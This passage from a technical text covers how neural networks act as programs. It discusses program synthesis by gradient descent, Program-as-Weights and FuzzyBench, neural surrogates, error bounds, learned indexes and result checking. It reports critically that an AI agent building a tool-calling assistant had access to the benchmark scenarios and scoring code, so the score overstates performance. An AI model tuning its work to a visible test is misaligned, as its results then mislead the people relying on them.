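Failed training runs alone are weak evidence that training cannot find a rule. The researchers had claimed that gradient descent could not learn to tell valid Sudoku grids from invalid ones. Networks scored between 52% and 60% in the 8,000-step runs used to choose settings. After 30,000 steps with a low learning rate, every network at both widths classified all 12,000 test grids correctly, and the researchers withdrew the claim.

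A likely reason for the difference from Luhn is that part of a Sudoku grid can be enough to prove the grid invalid. Two equal digits in one row make it invalid whatever the other 79 cells contain, so a network that has learned to check a single row already does better than chance. The trained networks may still not be exact, because by the zero-failure bound, 12,000 correct answers without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate on such a test mix is below about 0.025%.

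After this experience, Bhattacharjee and colleagues accept an explanation for a failure only if a tuned training run and a theorem both support it. The calendar explanation meets that standard, and the Luhn explanation meets it in part. The Roman numeral, maze and addition results still have no proven cause. Some tasks may need only more data. On a network-routing task, tuned training on 3,000 examples reached about 98%, while earlier untuned runs with ten to a hundred times more data reached 100%.

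### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

In 2016, *TerpreT*, by Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, compared gradient descent with three other ways of finding a program: an integer programming solver, an SMT solver and Solar-Lezama's sketching tool. All four methods were tested on the same twelve tasks. Each task was to find a short program, such as a logic circuit or a few lines of assembly code, from 5 to 16 input-output examples. The gradient method replaced every open choice in the program with a probability distribution, much as Bunel and colleagues did in their neural compiler.

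The sketching tool solved all twelve tasks within the four-hour limit. The SMT and integer programming solvers each solved eight. Gradient descent solved six, one of them in only 5% of runs with the best settings. On a full adder, a circuit that adds three bits, the SMT solver took 1.9 seconds, while all 2,400 runs of gradient descent failed. With five times as many steps, three of 2,400 succeeded. The eight examples for this task are the circuit's complete truth table, so any program that fits them is exact. For the tasks on lists, a program can fit all five examples and still be wrong.

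Gaunt and colleagues built a simpler puzzle to find out why gradient descent gets stuck. K bits form a ring, the first bit is 0, and each bit must equal its neighbours. The only solution is all zeros. Gradient descent works with the probability that each bit is 1, and it can arrive at a pattern such as

0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0

The bits at 0.5 have a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other, so the gradient contributions from the two sides cancel. The remaining bits are at 0 or 1, where the softmax has no slope. The gradient is therefore zero for every bit, although the puzzle is not solved. The number of such traps grows exponentially with K. From random starts, gradient descent found the solution in every run for K = 4, in 14% of runs for K = 16 and in none for K = 32. With added noise and careful tuning, it worked up to K = 64 but not at K = 128.

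Gradient descent succeeded on the full adder in 45% of runs when it could use 30 gates and 8 wires, but in none when it had only the minimum of 5 gates and 4 wires. The sketching tool generally became slower with the extra parts. Gradient descent's improvement with extra parts may be part of why large networks train well. On the Luhn checksum, however, quadrupling the width made no difference.

### Recent results on both sides

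*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) found a similar gap on 20 unpublished families of puzzle games. Language models read each game's source code and wrote weights for a fixed network. With feedback, the four strongest models wrote weights that solved 33% to 56% of episodes on new levels. When the same network was trained on the levels the language models had been shown, it solved at most 11%. The network was large enough, since it could fit the new levels when trained on them directly. Lehmann stresses that this mostly compares access to information, since training had only 15 to 30 starting positions per family and no rules.

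The best counterexample is parity, a kind of checksum. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained networks to report whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. As with Luhn, leaving out a single bit of a random sequence makes the answer unpredictable. But networks trained on short sequences (in one case, all those up to ten bits) sometimes gave correct answers on sequences of up to 10,000 bits.

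These networks are *recurrent*, meaning that they read one bit at a time, apply the same weights at each step, and carry the result forward in their activations. If two sequences lead to exactly the same activations, the network will respond identically to whatever follows. Van Rossem and Saxe found that gradient descent tends to merge the activations of two sequences when the correct answers are the same for both from then on. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. Once enough have merged, the network behaves like a machine with finitely many states, so checking each state's transitions covers sequences of every length. Merging requires enough training data and small starting weights.

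The training data also included very short sequences, which gave training an easy case to start from, because the answer for a single bit is the bit itself. The Luhn network has separate weights for each position, so what it learns about one digit does not carry over to the next. A curriculum that began with two random digits did not help. Reusing weights is not enough by itself, since the maze network also reuses them. A running parity needs only two states however long the sequence is, while the distances in a maze grow with its size.

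Training can recover an exact rule if the examples spell out its steps. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves this for binary addition and multiplication. Each training example states one local rule, for instance that two ones in the same column give 0 and carry 1. For two 10-bit numbers, 40 examples are enough. The trained networks run repeatedly, and rounding their output to whole bits after each step keeps small errors from building up. The proof covers the average of many two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, and the result is exact with high probability.

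The calculator network of Bhattacharjee and colleagues was trained on about 3,300 examples across five operations, each giving only the inputs and the final answer. It got roughly half of the unseen additions right. To write the 40 examples, someone has to know how to add and break the procedure into steps, which is close to giving the network the specification.

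## Program-as-Weights: functions with no exact specification

Someone could write down the rules for the checksum and the calendar, but nobody has such a rule for many everyday tasks, such as flagging urgent emails. A programmer might have the program look for words like "today" and "immediately". But advertisements for a sale that ends today contain such words too, and a colleague can write "the paper is due at 11:59 and the PDF still won't compile" without using either. One could prove that the program flags exactly the messages with a word on its list, but the proof would be nearly useless to the user because it wouldn't show that those messages are the urgent ones.

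*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks *fuzzy functions*. People find them intuitive, but crisp rules don't capture them. Other examples are ranking search results by what the user meant and repairing malformed JSON, a text format for structured data. Developers often send these tasks to a large language model over the internet, but then they pay for every call, and the provider may change the model without telling them. Program-as-Weights, or PAW, uses a larger model once to turn a description of the function into a small file of weights. The function then runs on the user's own computer.

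### From a description to a file of weights

The user starts with a description in plain English, such as "Classify if this email requires immediate attention". A 4-billion-parameter language model from the open-weight Qwen3 family rewrites the description as a *pseudo-program*, which is a cleaned-up statement of the task followed by a few invented inputs with their outputs. The researchers use this model without further training.

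A second copy of the model, which they did train, is the *compiler*. It reads the description and the pseudo-program and produces an *adapter*, a correction to the weights of another network. The adapter is of a common type called LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million weights. With 64 columns in B and 64 rows in A, the correction needs only 131,072. The compiler does not choose even these one by one. Training has fixed 64 basis matrices A₁, …, A₆₄ for each type of weight matrix in the network, and another 64 for B. The compiler only chooses how much of each to use:

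A = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₆₄A₆₄

The compiler is thus part of a hypernetwork like the one that generated weights for modular addition, except that the input is an English description instead of the prime p.

The adapter modifies the *interpreter*, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whose weights never change. The interpreter receives the pseudo-program and the user's input and writes the output one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every function uses the same interpreter with a different adapter. Compiling a function takes 2.3 seconds on the researchers' server, and the compressed adapter is 23 megabytes. In the documentation of ProgramAsWeights, the software that implements the method, the email function returns "immediate" for a request for a signature by the end of the day and "wait" for a newsletter about a spring picnic.

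### What the training objective rewards

Each training example consists of a description, an input and a reference output. The loss is cross-entropy, as in modular addition. It is the average of −ln q over the tokens of the reference output, where q is the probability that the interpreter, with the adapter attached, assigns to a token given the tokens before it. The gradient passes through the fixed interpreter back to the compiler.

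Averaging the loss over tokens favours long answers that are nearly right. Suppose the reference output is a JSON record of 50 tokens. The interpreter assigns probability 1 to 49 of them. For the remaining token, a digit, it gives the correct value a probability just under one half and a wrong value slightly more, so it writes the wrong digit. The loss is about ln 2 / 50, or 0.014. A one-word label that the interpreter gets right with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, more than seven times as high.

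The objective also rewards matching the exact wording of the reference. An extra space after a colon doesn't change the meaning of a JSON record, but the loss penalizes it. The loss also has no term for the consequences of an error, so for the same probability of the correct label, missing an urgent email is penalized as much as flagging a newsletter as urgent.

### FuzzyBench

The compiler has to learn from many different functions, so Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to generate them. The model wrote descriptions in more than 800 categories, then eight input-output pairs for each description. The resulting data set, FuzzyBench, contains 10 million examples. The researchers set aside a tenth of the descriptions for testing, so the compiler had never seen the test functions.

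The main results come from a "verified" test set, which contains only examples where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini agreed on the output. This filter removes ambiguous examples, but it probably also removes some clear but hard ones that one of the two models got wrong.

The score is *exact match*, the share of outputs identical to the reference. The researchers compared PAW with two Qwen3 models, the interpreter without an adapter and a 32-billion-parameter model, both given the description as a prompt.

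| Test set | Source of reference outputs | Qwen3-0.6B, prompt only | PAW | Qwen3-32B, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzyBench, verified | GPT-5.2, with GPT-5-mini agreeing | 9.84% | 73.78% | 68.70% |
| FuzzyBench, unfiltered | GPT-5.2 | 17.26% | 57.20% | 53.20% |
| 1,618 descriptions from users | GPT-5.4 | 32.32% | 50.68% | 51.85% |

The adapter clearly helps the small model on all three test sets. PAW beats Qwen3-32B, which needs about fifty times as much memory, only on FuzzyBench, the kind of data the compiler trained on. On descriptions that people had submitted to the public demo, PAW was 1.17 points behind, a difference of 19 functions out of 1,618 that could be chance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, another open-weight model in the comparison, outperformed Qwen3-32B with 85.45% on the verified set, though it may have an advantage in matching the format of answers from other OpenAI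 models.

Two annotators reviewed 100 random test examples to check whether people would give the same answers as GPT-5.2. For each example, one annotator saw the original description and the other saw only the pseudo-program. Neither saw the reference output. They wrote an output whenever they considered the task unambiguous. With the original descriptions, they found 98 tasks unambiguous, and 92 of their outputs matched the reference. With the pseudo-programs, they found all 100 unambiguous, and 88 outputs matched. The pseudo-programs seemed clearer but led to the reference output slightly less often, perhaps because rewriting the descriptions had changed some of the tasks. The difference is small for a sample of this size.

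Many FuzzyBench tasks are not very fuzzy. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for "testable" functions and favoured tasks that programmers often solve with complicated text patterns. One batch covers type checking and Boolean satisfiability, which have exact definitions. When the researchers sorted 200 random descriptions by hand, 81 involved repairing or validating formats. Only 12 involved custom classification and filtering, the family closest to flagging urgent emails. PAW got 11 of the 16 examples for those 12 descriptions right. The headline score therefore provides little evidence about the tasks that best justify the method.

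Older data sets fill part of this gap. On IMDB film reviews, PAW was right 90.64% of the time, compared with 66.88% for the same small model without an adapter.

### The comparison with generated Python

Even if people can't write the rule for a task, a language model might write code that does it well enough. Zhang and colleagues ran a generated Python program and a PAW program on four test examples for each of 100 FuzzyBench descriptions. They report in the main text that the Python program failed all four examples for 33 descriptions, and that PAW got 63.6% of the examples for those 33 right.

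The code's failures determined which descriptions went into that group. Its score there is zero by construction, and any other method that is ever right will do better. One could equally pick the 30 descriptions for which the code got all four examples right. The appendix gives PAW's score for every group, from which the totals follow:

| Examples the Python program got right | Descriptions | Python | PAW |
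|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 33 | 0% | 63.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 5 | 25% | 80.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 14 | 50% | 75.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 18 | 75% | 65.3% |
| 4 of 4 | 30 | 100% | 80.8% |
| All | 100 | 51.8% | 71.5% |

PAW still produced more correct outputs overall, 286 out of 400 against 207 for the code. But where the code was right on all four examples, replacing it with PAW would have introduced 23 errors in 120 outputs.

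The code's errors also cluster in certain programs. If each output had an independent 51.8% chance of being right, about five programs would have failed all four examples and about seven would have passed all four. The actual numbers were 33 and 30. A generated program seems to get a function mostly right or mostly wrong, though some of the 33 may only have used a different output format from the reference, which exact match counts as an error. A developer who tries a few examples will quickly notice a program that fails all of them. The appendix does not show whether PAW's errors cluster in the same way. If they are scattered, a few trials will often miss them.

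PAW's lead over generated code depends on the code and the task. Generated Python scored 35.81% in the paper's main comparison and 48.44% on another sample, for which GPT-5.2 wrote the programs. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, PAW scored 95.82% and generated code scored 50.35%, about the same as guessing. On a set of text messages, generated code scored higher than PAW, 86.41% to 80.77%, on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

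### A minute of training for each function

PAW's compiler takes the same few seconds for every function. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) starts with the adapter that compiler produces and trains it further for the given function. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 write 2,400 examples from the user's description, and 100 steps of gradient descent adjust the adapter to fit them. In the paper's tests, this took 51 seconds, compared with 3.5 for PAW's compiler.

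They tested the method on FuzzyBench-Hard, a part of FuzzyBench for which the fast compiler had produced no exact matches. GPT-5.5 was given the description, the input, the reference output and the program's output, and judged whether the program's output correctly applied the description. By this standard the fast compiler scored 22.4% and the new method 83.6%.

The fast compiler's failures define this test set, just as the code's failures defined the group of 33 descriptions, so a different method would do somewhat better on it even if it were no better overall. The 22.4% also shows that the judge accepted more than a fifth of the outputs that exact match had rejected.

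The test set also seems to be small. Deng and colleagues do not give its size, but 22.4% and 83.6% correspond to 15 and 56 out of 67, and the scores from their tuning experiments are also multiples of 1/67. With 67 items, the 95% confidence interval around 83.6% would run from about 73% to 91%. One tuning run with the same number of examples, batch size and steps also scored 83.6%, so the tuning and test items may be the same, which would make the result somewhat optimistic.

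The judge's verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 97.7% of 128 outputs. However, the judge, GPT-5.5, also wrote some of the training examples. If it misinterprets a description, its examples can train the adapter to make the same error, and it can later accept the result. The judge's input includes a reference output from a different model, which should catch some of these cases.

### Unclear descriptions and unreliable programs

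In these experiments, a "correct" output can be one that is identical to GPT-5.2's, identical to GPT-5.4's, acceptable to GPT-5.5, or acceptable to a person. The choice can change the score substantially. Zhang and colleagues read PAW's outputs for 100 of the descriptions from users and accepted 65%, though only 48% matched the reference exactly. The other outputs they accepted were correct but in a different format.

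A program's output can be wrong because the program is unreliable, or impossible to judge because the description is unclear. One way to tell which is to give several people the same description and input. If they agree on an answer and the program gives a different one, the program is wrong. If they disagree, the description is unclear for that input, and someone has to decide what the function should do before anyone can count errors.

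Some of PAW's errors clearly come from the program itself. When the researchers inspected outputs by hand, they found unit conversions that were slightly off and text positions that were wrong by a few characters. Each of these tasks has one right answer, which ordinary code can compute exactly, as it can for the Luhn check. A clearer description would not necessarily fix the errors.

Other problems start with the description. One FuzzyBench task was to split a line of comma-separated data into fields, but its description did not specify an output format. The model generated a pseudo-program that specified a list of strings, which was a reasonable choice but was made without the user's input. The user can read and correct such a choice in the pseudo-program, but not in the adapter.

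ProgramAsWeights' *Event-Driven Log Monitoring* describes a case where the developers had to work out what they wanted. They needed a function to watch the log of a long computation and raise an alert when something important happened. A search for "error" matched the routine entry `error_count=0` but missed "CUDA out of memory", which means the graphics card has run out of memory. They then compiled a description of a function that alerts on "important" lines, but the result flagged routine output that looked unusual. A third version worked. It included four sample lines with the desired answers: no alert for a routine progress report, and an alert for a saved checkpoint, a program crash and the end of training.

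The examples clarify the request but don't define the function on every possible line. The same output could be right for one user and wrong for another, since someone who saves a checkpoint every minute would not want an alert each time. Checking that the function is exact on all log lines would require the right answer for every line, but estimating its error rate requires answers only for a sample, which the person who will receive the alerts can provide.

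### What the fixed file keeps

A compiled function is still useful software even though nobody can prove it correct. ProgramAsWeights' *How It Works* explains that the compiled file bundles the adapter with the pseudo-program, and that the same description and compiler version always give the same program ID. Developers can store the file, give it a version number and ship it with their own code, and changes to a remote model cannot alter it.

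The ProgramAsWeights package page describes local runs as "fully deterministic". Repeating a run exactly also requires the same interpreter in the same number format. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on 4,096 examples, compressing the interpreter's weights to about 4 bits and the adapter's to 4 bits lowered the score from 65.80% to 64.53%, so at least 52 outputs changed from right to wrong. Developers therefore have to keep the interpreter version fixed along with the file.

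If they do, their test results stay valid. The function will give an email the same label today as it did last month, whether that label was right or wrong, and developers can run a thousand of their own emails through a new version before they adopt it. But a correct label for one email doesn't guarantee a correct label for a reworded copy. Zhang and colleagues compare the adapter to a compiled binary, which people can't easily read either. However, a binary usually has source code that specifies what it should compute, whereas the weights determine the pseudo-program's output on most inputs.

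The developers recommend neural functions for fuzzy judgments and ordinary code for structured logic. ProgramAsWeights' *Tool Calling with a 10-Function Pipeline* applies this to an assistant that uses tools such as a weather service and a calendar. Ten compiled functions choose the tool and extract details such as city names, while ordinary code handles dates and message formats. The assistant scored 93% on a benchmark of 15 scenarios. The documentation warns that the AI agent that built the assistant had access to the scenarios and the scoring code, so the score does not show how well the assistant would handle new requests.

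Deng and colleagues advise developers who need guaranteed correctness to validate the outputs or keep deterministic code in control. What validation can guarantee depends on the task. A parser can confirm that a repaired record is well-formed JSON, but if the original broke off mid-number, no parser can recover the missing digits. There is no comparable check for whether an email has been correctly labeled as urgent, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to limit what the program may do with the label, for example by letting it use the label to sort the inbox but never to delete a message.

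## Approximate parts inside larger programs: neural surrogates and learned indexes

A wrong urgency label does little damage if the program only uses it to sort an inbox. Other programs compare a network's output with a threshold or feed it into a further calculation, where a small error can become a large one. A *neural surrogate* replaces an existing routine with a network that imitates it, so the network's errors reach the rest of the program. In a *learned index*, a model only guesses a record's position in a database, and ordinary code then searches around that position until it finds the record.

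### Replacing a routine with a network

Surrogates of this kind come from approximate computing, a field that saves time or energy by letting parts of a program be slightly wrong. *Neural Acceleration for General-Purpose Approximate Programs* (Esmaeilzadeh, Sampson and colleagues, 2012) describes a compiler that replaces functions with small neural networks. The programmer marks a function that runs often and can tolerate imprecision. The function must have a fixed number of inputs and outputs and no side effects. The compiler runs the program on sample data, records the function's inputs and outputs, and trains networks with up to 30 different layouts on them. It then replaces each call to the function with a call to a special circuit that runs the best network.

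One of the six test programs finds edges in an image. Its central function, the Sobel filter, takes a 3 × 3 square of pixels and estimates how sharply the brightness changes there. A single image of 512 × 512 pixels provides 262,144 training examples, and a network with eight hidden units is enough to approximate the filter. The code that works out which nine pixels to read stays as it is, because a slightly wrong memory address could crash the program.

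In simulations of a processor with such a circuit, the programs ran 2.3 times as fast on average and used about a third of the energy. The errors look similar across programs, but they measure different things:

| Program | Network's mean squared error | Error of the whole program | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | 0.00002 | 7.22% | average relative error |
| Joint angles of a robot arm | 0.00563 | 7.50% | average relative error |
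| Do two triangles intersect? | 0.00530 | 7.32% | share of wrong answers |
| JPEG compression | 0.00890 | 9.56% | difference between images |
| Grouping colours (k-means) | 0.00169 | 6.18% | difference between images |
| Sobel filter | 0.00234 | 3.44% | difference between images |

The network's own error doesn't predict the program's error well. The Fourier transform has by far the most accurate network, yet its output error is about the same as the robot arm program's. The figures for whole programs include errors that build up when the function runs repeatedly. The triangle program decides whether two triangles intersect, so each answer is either right or wrong, and it gets about one pair in fourteen wrong.

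### Surrogates from program text

That compiler has to train a network from scratch for each function. In *Learning to Compile Programs to Neural Networks*, Weber, Michel and colleagues (2024) trained a hypernetwork, CompNet, that maps the text of a C function to starting weights for its surrogate. The surrogate has nine inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output, for a total of 65 weights. The user then trains the surrogate further on examples from the function.

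The researchers collected 69,083 numerical, deterministic C functions from public code and used 37,772 that suited this layout. They measure a surrogate by its risk, where the loss is the squared difference between its output and the original function's. The original function serves as the specification, so a perfect surrogate would reproduce the function's bugs.

After the further training, surrogates that started from CompNet's weights had an average test error 9.5 times lower than surrogates that started from random weights, across 1,000 functions CompNet had not seen. On four functions from the 2012 study, the error was 1.9 times lower. These are squared errors, so a factor of 9.5 means the typical error was about three times smaller.

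Results vary widely around these averages. CompNet's weights brought no improvement in roughly 21% of combinations of function and amount of training data, or in 36% for the four older functions. Most of the gain on those four comes from the distance calculation in k-means, where the improvement factor is 7.85. The other three average about 1.2. On unseen functions, 3.5% of the CompNet results had a test error of exactly zero. The researchers left these out because the ratio would have been infinite.

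A ratio doesn't show how large the remaining error is. Weber and colleagues report separately that the error was low enough for the intended applications, but they don't give a bound that holds for every input.

More recent work has generated networks from other kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues compile English descriptions of fuzzy functions into networks, and language models can write weights after reading a game's source code. Ordinary code still works better for tasks it can do. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), every model's programs scored higher than its networks, and Lehmann also recommends writing a program when a program can solve the task.

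A surrogate therefore needs another justification, such as speed on special hardware or the option to train it further, for instance to bring a physics simulation closer to measurements. Further training doesn't always work with weights that a language model has written. In Lehmann's games, a single standard reinforcement learning update removed most of a network's success.

### How errors combine

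Suppose a surrogate's output is off by at most ε, and the program passes it to a function h. If h is *Lipschitz* with constant L, then

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y

and h's result is off by at most Lε. If a program runs n such steps in a row and each adds a new error of up to ε, the final error is at most

ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

For ε = 0.001 and ten steps, this comes to 0.002 if L is 0.5, 0.01 if L is 1, and 1.02 if L is 2.

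The calculation requires the largest error, but the error reported in training is usually an average. A mean squared error of 0.00002 over 10,000 test inputs could come from an error of about 0.0045 on every input, or from an error of about 0.45 on one input and none on the others.

A branch can break the Lipschitz condition. Suppose a bank's program charges a $35 fee when a surrogate's estimate of an account balance is below zero. If the true balance is 0.001 and the surrogate returns −0.001, the customer pays the fee. A more accurate surrogate would make such errors rarer, but each would still cost $35. A wrong branch does less harm when the jump is small. The Sobel filter, for example, replaces any result of 0.7071 or more with 0.7070, so taking the wrong branch near that threshold changes the result by only about 0.0001.

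A programmer who has a proven error bound ε for the surrogate can make the branch on x < 0 exact again. If the surrogate's output is further than ε from zero, the true value must have the same sign. Otherwise, the program can run the original routine.

For steps that are either right or wrong, Dijkstra's formula p^N gives the probability that all N steps succeed, if each succeeds with probability p and they fail independently. With twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time, this is 0.99^20, or 82%. Without independence, the figure can be anything from 80%, if no two steps fail on the same input, to 99%, if they all fail on the same inputs.

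Even this range assumes that each step is still 99% accurate inside the program, where its inputs come from the step before. If a network fails only on handwritten documents, which make up 1% of its test set, it will get every input wrong when an earlier step sends it only handwritten documents.

Exact contracts combine without any such assumption. Suppose f turns every input satisfying P into an output satisfying Q, and g turns every input satisfying Q into an output satisfying R. Then running f followed by g leads from P to R, which is one of the rules in Hoare's logic. For example, a function might remove the spaces from a typed card number and return either sixteen digits or an error message. If it does so for every possible input, the precondition of `luhn_valid` holds whenever it receives a number, regardless of how often each number occurs. A worst-case error bound is also a contract,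 so it can pass through a chain of steps when an average error can't.

### Two meanings of a program that calls a network

A contract for a program that calls a network can refer to either of two semantics, both defined in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A program's *evaluation semantics* is what it returns when it runs with its actual networks. Its *ground truth semantics* is what it would return if every network call gave the true label. The two semantics treat ordinary functions the same way.

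One of their examples is a program that counts the amounts above 5 dollars in a handwritten ledger. A network reads the digits, and ordinary code compares and counts them. In one ledger, the four amounts are a 3, a 0 that looks like an 8, a digit that is either 6 or 9, and a 7. If the network reads the 0 as an 8, the program returns 3 instead of 2. The output is then wrong, even though the program is correct under the ground truth semantics.

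This causes trouble for a tool that searches for a program that fits a set of examples. If the user gives 2 as the right answer for this ledger, the tool rejects the correct program because it returns 3 on the misread ledger. The tool keeps a program that counts only 7s and 8s, since that program returns 2.

Barnaby and colleagues therefore replace each label with a set of plausible labels, here {0, 8} for the second digit and {6, 9} for the third. They obtain the sets through *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that makes them large enough to include the true label with a chosen probability. The correct program now returns the set {2, 3}, which includes the user's answer, so the tool keeps that program along with many others. The tool then asks the user for more labels or examples, choosing the question that will eliminate the most programs in the worst case. Once the user says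 that the second digit is a 0, the program that counts 7s and 8s can only return 1, and the tool discards it.

In tests on 112 tasks, the tool found the intended program for 98%, after about five questions on average. Earlier methods found it for at most 65%. These figures count programs that are correct under the ground truth semantics. On a new ledger, the network can still misread a digit, and the correct program will then return the wrong count. One can prove exactly only that the count is right if all the labels are right. How often the labels are right has to be estimated statistically.

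### Learned indexes

Databases often keep records sorted by a key, such as a timestamp, and use an index to find a record's position. The standard choice is a *B-tree*, which narrows the range of possible positions step by step. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a model that predicts the position from the key. After training, they run the model on every stored key and record its largest error in each direction. The position of any stored key must then lie within those errors of the prediction, so a search of that range finds it.

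Take eight keys and a very simple model, which divides the key by 10 and drops the decimals:

```
position      0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
key           5  12  31  33  35  52  68  71
prediction    0   1   3   3   3   5   6   7
error         0   0  -1   0  +1   0   0   0
```

The model is wrong about two keys, but never by more than one position. To look up 35, the program predicts position 3, searches positions 2 to 4, and finds 35 at position 4. Running the model on every stored key tests it exhaustively, which is practical because the domain consists only of those keys.

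Kraska and colleagues train their models on squared error, which doesn't guarantee that a search will find the record. The guarantee comes from measuring the models' maximum errors after training and searching the whole window those errors define. A less accurate model has a wider window, so the search takes longer but still finds the record.

The initial learned index was far too slow. A network with two layers of 32 units took about 80,000 nanoseconds to make a prediction, while a B-tree took about 300 for the whole traversal. Much of the delay came from the machine-learning software. A single small network also captured only the overall distribution of the keys and missed the fine detail. The revised design uses a first model to choose among thousands of simple linear models, each with its own recorded search window.

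On about 200 million map locations, a learned index with 10,000 linear models took 98 nanoseconds per lookup and 0.15 megabytes of memory. The fastest B-tree took 265 nanoseconds and 13 megabytes. The speed advantage was much smaller on the logs of a university website, where class schedules and holidays make the timestamps hard to predict. On those logs, the learned index took 222 nanoseconds and the B-tree took 260. If a linear model's worst error is above a set limit, the software can replace that model with a B-tree.

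Similar precautions can rule out one kind of error, while the rate of another is only estimated from data. A *Bloom filter* is a compact data structure for testing whether a key belongs to a set. It sometimes gives a false alarm but never misses a key in the set. A trained classifier can also miss keys. In one of the designs by Kraska and colleagues, a classifier gives each key a score, and the score selects one bit in a table. The program sets the bits of all stored keys to 1 in advance, so the bit for a stored key is always 1, however bad the classifier is. An ordinary Bloom filter then removes some of the false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this combination needed 27% less memory than a Bloom filter alone. The false-alarm rate is an average over validation data and could be higher for other queries.

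### Absent keys and updates

The recorded errors cover only stored keys. If someone looks up 40 in the example above, the model predicts position 4, and the program finds 33, 35 and 52 at positions 3 to 5. It can safely report that 40 is absent, since a stored 40 would have to be in that window.

Range queries are harder. To list all keys from 60 upwards, the index must find the first key that is at least 60. The simple model predicts position 6, and the search correctly finds 68. This works for every absent key because the model is *monotonic*, meaning its prediction never falls as the key rises. A neural network need not be monotonic. It could make the same predictions as the simple model for all eight stored keys and still predict position 0 for 60. The program would then search positions 0 and 1, find only smaller keys, and start the list at position 2, wrongly including 31, 33, 35 and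 52.

One can prevent this by forcing the model to be monotonic or by widening the search whenever the answer lies at the edge of the window. Kraska and colleagues suggest both. It is also easy to tell whether an answer is right. Position i is the correct start for a range from x if the key at i is at least x and the key just before it is smaller. These two comparisons are enough, whatever the model predicted. (At either end of the list, one is enough.)

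Updates can also invalidate the recorded errors. Inserting 6 into the list moves every later key up by one, so 35 ends up at position 5. The model still predicts 3, so the program searches positions 2 to 4 and reports that 35 is missing. The other eight keys are still within their windows, so a few test lookups could easily miss the fault. Adding 80 at the end would have done no harm, because the model correctly predicts position 8 for it. Kraska and colleagues propose keeping new records in a separate buffer and periodically merging them into the main list, with retraining if necessary. The program then has to search the buffer as well, but the recorded errors remain valid for the main list until the merge.

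*Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf, Kraska and colleagues, 2020) compared three learned indexes with well-tuned conventional ones on four real data sets, and found that learned indexes can be faster for data that sits in memory and does not change. *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* (Vashisth, Michaud and colleagues, 2026) reports that production systems still do not use learned indexes. It suggests this is partly because no learned index handles simultaneous updates and storage on disk as well as a B-tree does.

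Researchers have added learned indexes to RocksDB, a database engine that collects new records in memory and then writes them to files that never change. These files suit a learned index because an error bound that holds when the engine writes a file holds for as long as the file exists. For the files, they use PGM, which fixes the maximum error in advance and covers the keys with as few straight-line segments as that limit allows.

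The tables in memory were harder to index. Vashisth and colleagues used an index that leaves gaps between keys, so that an insertion moves only a few of them. But a table filled up in about 0.4 seconds, roughly a third of the time the index needed to adapt to its data. They solved this by passing the index's structure from one table to the next. Their system wrote up to 1.5 times and read up to 2.1 times as fast as earlier research systems with learned indexes.

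### Checking the result

The two comparisons that confirm the start of a range are an example of *result checking*, a general method that Blum and Kannan developed in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A result checker takes an input and the program's output and decides whether the output is right. To check a subtraction a − b = c, it can add b to c and compare the sum with a. The check proves nothing about other inputs, but it doesn't depend on how the program works, which is useful when the program is a network whose weights nobody can interpret.

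Sorting is a good candidate for output checking. The output is correct if it is in order and contains the same elements as the input. One pass through the list checks the order. The second condition rules out outputs such as 1, 2, 2 for the input 3, 1, 2. A checker can test it quickly by using a hash function to assign a random-looking number to each possible value and comparing the totals of the two lists. Deavours implemented a sorting checker based on hash functions. Such a checker can accept a wrong output by chance, but the programmer can make this very unlikely for any input. The probability comes from the checker's random choices, so unlike a measured accuracy, it does not depend on which inputs are common.

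When a check fails, the program can fall back on slower exact code. If the checker is correct, the final output is then correct on every input, and the network's accuracy affects only how often the slow code runs. The checker is usually short enough to verify. If there is no exact code, the program can at least report a failure. It can also check inputs before running the network and reject those outside the domain on which the network has been proved exact.

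For many surrogates, checking the output would take too long. The robot-arm network takes a target point and returns two joint angles. A check could use two sines and two cosines to compute where those angles would put the end of the arm, then compare that position with the target. But the original routine makes only four function calls, so the check would probably use up most of the time the network saves. For the Sobel filter, the obvious check is to run the original filter, which would leave no time saved.

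A check that takes little computation can also miss some errors. Suppose a network reads card numbers from photos and gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It reads all sixteen digits correctly on 85% of cards. On nearly 14% it gets exactly one digit wrong, and the Luhn check rejects all of these readings, so the program can ask for another photo. If the wrong digits are random, the check accepts about one in nine of the readings with two or more errors. About one accepted reading in 700 is then wrong, compared with about one in seven without the check.

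An urgency label has no check digit that a program could use to detect errors. A second network could label the same email, but the program can't determine which label is right if they differ, and both networks may have made the same mistake if they match.

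## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a trained network

When a network replaces a large table to save storage, the table isn't available to check the network's answers. Instead, we can prove something about all of those answers before anyone uses the network. A standard test case for such proofs is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder.

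### From a table to 45 networks

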